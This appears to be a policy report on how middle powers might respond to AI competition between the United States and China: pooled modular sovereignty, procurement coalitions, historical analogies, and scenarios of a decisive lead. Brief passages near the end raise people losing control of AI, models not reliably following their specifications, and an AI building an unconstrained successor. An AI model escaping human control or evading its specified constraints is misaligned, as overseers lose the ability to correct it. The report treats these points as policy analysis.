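Brookings proposes that middle powers pool only what needs scale, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty". They would share major training runs, some basic research, computing power, testing and carefully controlled datasets, and each country would build its own applications on top of these. The coalition would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, telecoms and defence, where buyers may care more about which country's law governs the supplier than about price.

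The second part of the plan is reciprocal procurement. Governments would promise to spend a fixed share of certain budgets on the coalition's products and open their tenders to one another's companies. A supplier with firm orders can borrow against them, and early use produces data for improving the product. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Spending 1 per cent of that on shared AI systems would come to €20 billion a year, twice the maximum public contribution to the EU's gigafactories.

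Most public spending goes on items such as roads and medicines, so 1 per cent may be ambitious. International trade rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, although they contain security exceptions that Brookings wants governments to explore. SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence scheme, offers a partial precedent. Canada was the first country outside the EU to join, and RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* points out that this lets Canadian companies bid for SAFE contracts. Talks on full British participation collapsed in November 2025 over the entry fee.

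Modular sovereignty is less ambitious than the Moonshot, but it may not be much cheaper. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, compared with the tens of billions that existing European and national schemes could provide. Brookings suggests starting small, with a few governments and companies funding a joint project based on Noetra's work in Japan. The Japanese government would first have to open Noetra's models to users abroad.

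### What governments have actually agreed

At Davos, Mark Carney called for coalitions that form around particular issues, and the former British foreign secretary Hague (2026) has since adopted the phrase. The speech received a standing ovation, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. But within weeks, Oxford Political Review saw a gap between the speech and actual coordination.

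Canada has a memorandum on AI with the EU that supports exchanges of staff and ideas and help for small companies, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). On 14 February 2026, Canadian and German ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Canada also issued joint statements on sovereign technology with Norway and Finland.

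Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told The Logic that working together would give Germany and Canada more scale and better access to talent. His example was the German software company SAP selling AI products with Cohere, a commercial partnership that requires much less cooperation than training a model together.

The broadest agreement came on 30 October in Montreal, where Carney and the EU's leaders launched an Alliance for the Future. In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), the two sides promise reciprocity in selected industries and more integrated supply chains. The most useful result for AI researchers was the access to European supercomputers that McLauchlan reported.

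Europe has the most shared public money. The EU and seven of its members committed €1.5 billion in December 2024 to AI supercomputing centres. The €10 billion maximum for the gigafactories would pay for about five weeks of Leicht's project. Brookings does not expect the first gigafactories to open until around mid-2028, while the hope in the Blueprint was for five by 2027.

Some smaller projects could solve technical problems for a future coalition, but none has a frontier developer's budget. The Trillion Parameter Consortium connects supercomputing centres and laboratories, including American ones, that want very large models for science. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train a model across borders without moving the data. In June 2026 India's BharatGen joined Project Tapestry, an attempt by several organisations to develop more capable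 AI together, according to *AI Alliance Advances Project Tapestry* (2026).

Governments are also joining coalitions that overlap or compete. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Canada was in favour but the meeting produced nothing binding. In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in an AI defence centre, according to *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Carney's approach lets a country join several groups at once, but each group needs staff and money, and the US State Department has drafted a warning against groups that conflict with Pax Silica.

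### How far do Airbus and CERN help?

Supporters of pooling resources often mention Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Airbus is the more encouraging example. France and Germany founded it in 1970 because no European company could compete on its own with the Americans, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. Its first aircraft used American engines, just as a coalition's data centres would use American chips.

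The Airbus project also survived the British government's withdrawal in 1969, before the company formally existed. The British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed to make the wings. Brookings adds that Airbus had a balance sheet, responsibility for finished products and binding orders from airlines. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association and many national agendas but no product that anyone was responsible for.

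The main difference between Airbus and an AI coalition is time. Airbus needed more than thirty years to catch Boeing, and an airliner can stay on sale for decades. A frontier model may be outdated within months, so a coalition would have to catch up and then keep paying to develop new models. Airlines also wanted a second supplier to bargain with, whereas AI customers already have several.

CERN's member governments have shared the cost of its equipment for generations, each paying according to national income, a formula that could also work for an AI project. But CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, about an eightieth of what the Moonshot would need. Members of an AI project would also argue about secrets, military uses and which country's companies got the model first. CERN's members have no reason to fight over access to its discoveries, which it publishes.

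The Blueprint also cites the fusion project ITER, which is more of a warning. ITER's members supply many components in kind so that their own industries get the work, and this has contributed to long delays. The Blueprint suggests in-kind contributions too, but with a few core facilities and managers who can act quickly.

### Would members stay?

Washington could offer one member guaranteed access to American models in return for leaving. That country would save its share of the cost and might still be able to buy the coalition's model later. The others would have to pay more, which would make the next American offer more attractive. To discourage this, Leicht proposes making members commit most of their money in advance, and Brookings proposes taking away a defector's access to shared computers and contracts. Neither penalty would deter members much if the project were failing, which is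 when they would be most tempted to leave, because they would lose little by being excluded from a bad model.

The EU counts as one member in Leicht's plan, but it has 27 governments that compete over where to put data centres and whose company to support. New EU taxes to repay joint borrowing need unanimous approval and national ratification. Brookings suggests a bond for strategic AI, but expects legal challenges and notes that repayment of the EU's pandemic borrowing begins in 2028.

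Governments also don't own most of what they would pool. Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory to American customers, and SoftBank has far more money in OpenAI than in Noetra. These companies could lose business if their governments backed a rival. The coalition's developer would need customers for its model. Leicht accepts that governments might have to push companies to use it even when American models were available, which would hurt those companies if the coalition's model were worse.

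Britain could help organise a coalition without paying for a frontier model. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security and said many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). RUSI proposes that Britain and Canada work together on putting AI to use.

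Britain's closeness to Washington makes a larger role harder. Leicht considers it the ally most likely to qualify for an American exemption, and so an obvious target for an offer to leave the coalition. In September, the White House interrupted the AI Security Institute's access to new models even though there was no British rival to object to. Sharing test methods with France, Germany and Canada would risk much less than helping to build a competitor, and Britain could begin with staff and software it already has.

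## What happens to middle powers if one state gains a decisive lead?

Access deals and coalitions only work if middle powers still have something to bargain with in ten years. Some researchers doubt they will, because they think the first state to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at everything that matters for national power) could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this advantage as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

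Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly win any contest, from an overwhelming one, with which it would win with almost no losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone because it would suffer heavy losses in beating them. This is more reassuring for China than for Canada, which could inflict much smaller losses.

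### How AI might produce a decisive lead

The argument assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and there is good evidence that it does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes how automation could go further, with many copies of an automated researcher working around the clock as long as there is compute to run them. But experiments need chips too, so a thousand times as many researchers would not produce a thousand times as much progress.

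The second premise, that the leader's advantage compounds, is a conjecture. In April 2026 China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. If some measure of capability doubled every eight months, that lead would make the American models twice as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months and China stayed eight months behind, the American models would be 16 times as capable. But nobody knows whether China would stay eight months behind. It might copy the leader's methods or steal its models, although Delaney notes that it would have fewer chips to run them on.

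There is very little evidence for the third premise, that better AI brings economic and military superiority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists suggested routes to it, such as new weapons of mass destruction, cyberwarfare and automated industry. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Their answers are informed opinion, since this has never happened. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

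### Decline without a dramatic event

A middle power could also lose most of its influence gradually. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers take most of the profits, and that the best AI comes to dominate business and government. He then asks what happens to countries that don't build the best AI.

A Japanese machine maker whose foreign competitors have better AI could lose orders and cut jobs. The government would then collect less tax and spend more on the unemployed, while the profits from AI would go to developers that the United States can tax and Japan mostly cannot. *The Awareness Gap*, an earlier essay by Leicht, warned that a country in this position might be unable to pay for the welfare its displaced workers need.

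The government might respond by protecting Japanese AI and the companies that use it. Leicht thinks this would make things worse, because companies with inferior AI would fall further behind and need still more protection.

Life in a middle power could remain comfortable, and no single year might look like a disaster, even as the country fell behind the United States. Leicht says some Americans in the industry treat 5 per cent annual growth as a minimum for the United States. If the United States grew at that rate and a middle power grew by 1.5 per cent a year, the middle power would be about a third richer after 20 years, but its economy would be only half its previous size relative to the American one. It would therefore have less to spend on weapons, imports and foreign influence, relative to the United States, than it does now.

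Economic dominance by the leading state is easier to believe than a sudden military takeover, but it depends on who gets the profits from AI. Most companies that use AI still report no effect on productivity. Makers of widely useful technologies have often kept only a small part of the value, while their customers got the rest. If AI works the same way, Japan's factories could gain a lot from American models.

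Besides secure access and industries that AI makes more valuable, Leicht recommends Danish-style "flexicurity", under which employers can dismiss workers easily while the state pays them generous temporary benefits and retrains them. This would help people change jobs, but it is expensive, and a country on the periphery might lack the tax revenue to fund it.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) starts from more extreme assumptions. In its scenarios, the superpowers race to build superintelligence unless an international agreement prevents it. The race ends with one of them dominating the world, a trailing power attacking the leader before it is too late, or people losing control of the AI.

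According to the paper, middle powers can neither compete in this race nor stop it. Chip suppliers could delay the superpowers only until those states built their own supply chains. The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes for the best. The wager would succeed only if the superpower won the race, kept control of its AI, avoided a major war and then respected its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the wager would have a 24 per cent chance of success.

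Staying neutral would not protect a middle power from a major war or an uncontrolled AI. Betting on an alliance with the United States seems very risky, but the fair comparison is with a neutral country's chances. Japan, South Korea and Britain have already made much of this bet, since they are American allies for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

Evidence about the risk of a preventive attack is weak. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players in war games frequently started conflicts when their states were behind, to stop a rival from gaining lasting dominance. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that it sabotages American AI seriously enough to delay it by six months, and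 if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. These are personal judgements, but they imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be dangerously close to that conflict.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

A follow-up to the paper that described the Vassal's Wager proposes that middle powers join forces to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. This threshold is meant to let governments show their support before they have to confront anyone.

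The population threshold would be much harder to reach. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the world's people. They would need India or several other very populous countries to join them.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A state that continued dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. They would act together so that the target could not easily retaliate against a single member.

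The inspection system could come from a separate draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would include ways for states that distrust each other to verify compliance. It would also recognise a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities building superintelligence if other methods failed.

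The group hopes that trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the coalition grew. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last state outside would be isolated.

One critic objected that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The reply was that the agreement includes self-defence for this reason, and that severe sanctions might at least slow the superpowers while members prepared a military deterrent. It is hard to see what deterrent Canada or Japan could prepare against the United States in a few years.

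The critic also pointed out that Washington could put pressure on members one at a time. The group accepted that its first version had not dealt with this. It suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but said that members would ultimately need to believe superintelligence threatened their survival. Few governments seem to believe this. The import restrictions would be another obstacle, because members would have to give up the American models that most of them are trying to get access to.

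### Davidson's two stages

In May 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a plan for keeping middle powers on the American side. He expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States could end up with, for example, 99 per cent of world output. It has about a quarter now, so its economy would have to grow nearly 300-fold while all other economies stayed the same size. That would take about 60 years at 10 per cent a year, so his scenario requires growth far beyond anything on record.

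In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military weight as they could. Davidson wants them to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. They would host data centres, use a lot of AI and buy shares in developers in return for guaranteed access. They would also build what AI needs to affect the physical world, such as factories, robots, batteries and chips.

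Much of this is sensible, but shares alone may give a government little influence, as with SoftBank's stake in OpenAI.

Davidson's plan also requires middle powers to make a credible threat to turn to China, and sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, if Washington refuses them access. Taiwan, the most important chip supplier, is the least able to make this threat because China claims it as its own territory. Davidson also suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promises, but no American government is likely to accept them while it has a choice.

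The second stage is a backup in case one country still pulls far ahead. Middle powers would first ask for a slowdown. If that failed, they would ask the leader to design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks the United States might agree, since this would not limit how rich it could become and conquering its allies is not one of its important goals.

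A leading state's promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would not be enough on its own. Patell and Guest explain that a government may be sincere when it makes the promise but change its mind, or come under new leaders, once it has overwhelming power. They discuss writing respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. But training doesn't reliably make models follow such documents, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it. An AI that respected sovereignty might also help build a successor that did not, unless it refused to work on any model without the same rule.

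A rule that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because people could no longer correct the AI if it had bad goals. Davidson acknowledges that a truly binding version would permanently hand military and political power to AI, which might seem "insane" to Americans. He has also suggested a two-year commitment, which would be less drastic but would protect middle powers only if they regained some leverage in that time.

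Patell and Guest are a little more hopeful about weaker assurances, because a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only modest reassurance to decide against war. But they are writing about adversaries that could attack the United States. The United States has less reason to make burdensome promises to Canada or Britain, which would never attack it.

### Nuclear weapons and short-lived leads

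Nuclear weapons could limit what even a very advanced state can impose on others. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain dangerous to invade, even without advanced AI of its own, and could resist coercion over its most vital interests.

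To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons, disable the communications that control them or stop every missile in flight. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that submarines are especially hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, but the defender could respond with jamming and decoys. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, even if an attack destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, that country could still inflict vast damage with the rest.

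AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view, arguing that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A leading state could then build up its forces faster than others could build countermeasures. Fearon's case seems stronger for the next few years, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain that weapons it had never tested in war would work, but neither side can say much about what a superintelligence might invent.

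Among AI middle powers, Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan do not. Britain's nuclear weapons are all carried by submarines, and usually only one is on patrol, so an attacker would have few to find. Britain also draws its missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, which makes them less dependable as a defence against American domination. Nuclear weapons are even less useful for stopping AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls nuclear red lines in this field "hazy and terminal", because it would be unclear when a state had crossed one and the only response would be catastrophic. A nuclear arsenal also would not protect British tax revenue or give British companies better models.

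A lead may never last long enough to become decisive. The gap may stay small if progress is fairly slow or if rivals can keep stealing the best models. America's lead over China has been short so far, which supports this view, but it is weak evidence about a period of much faster research. Even if China kept up, middle powers would benefit only if it continued to share its models, and the Chinese government is already considering limits on sharing.

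### What could a government start now?

| Proposal | What a government could do now | What the full plan depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Access and physical industry | Negotiate contracts, expand factories and power supply | Very little; both are useful even if AI progress slows |
| Flexicurity | Reform unemployment insurance and retraining | Enough tax revenue to support displaced workers |
| AI that respects sovereignty | Ask developers to include the principle in their model specifications | American consent and reliable control of very advanced AI |
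| Agreement against superintelligence | Draft terms and look for members | A shared belief that the threat is near, and willingness to lose American AI |
| Kill switches | Very little | American consent to an extraordinary military risk |

Governments could also fund research on ways to verify what other countries are doing with their chips and models. Delaney recommends this research regardless of one's view of a race to superintelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute would be well suited to the work.

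Any agreement between the superpowers would need inspection methods too. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Middle powers could not impose that slowdown, but they could have inspection methods ready if Washington and Beijing wanted one. Unlike the import restrictions in the proposed agreement, this work would not require middle powers to give up American models.
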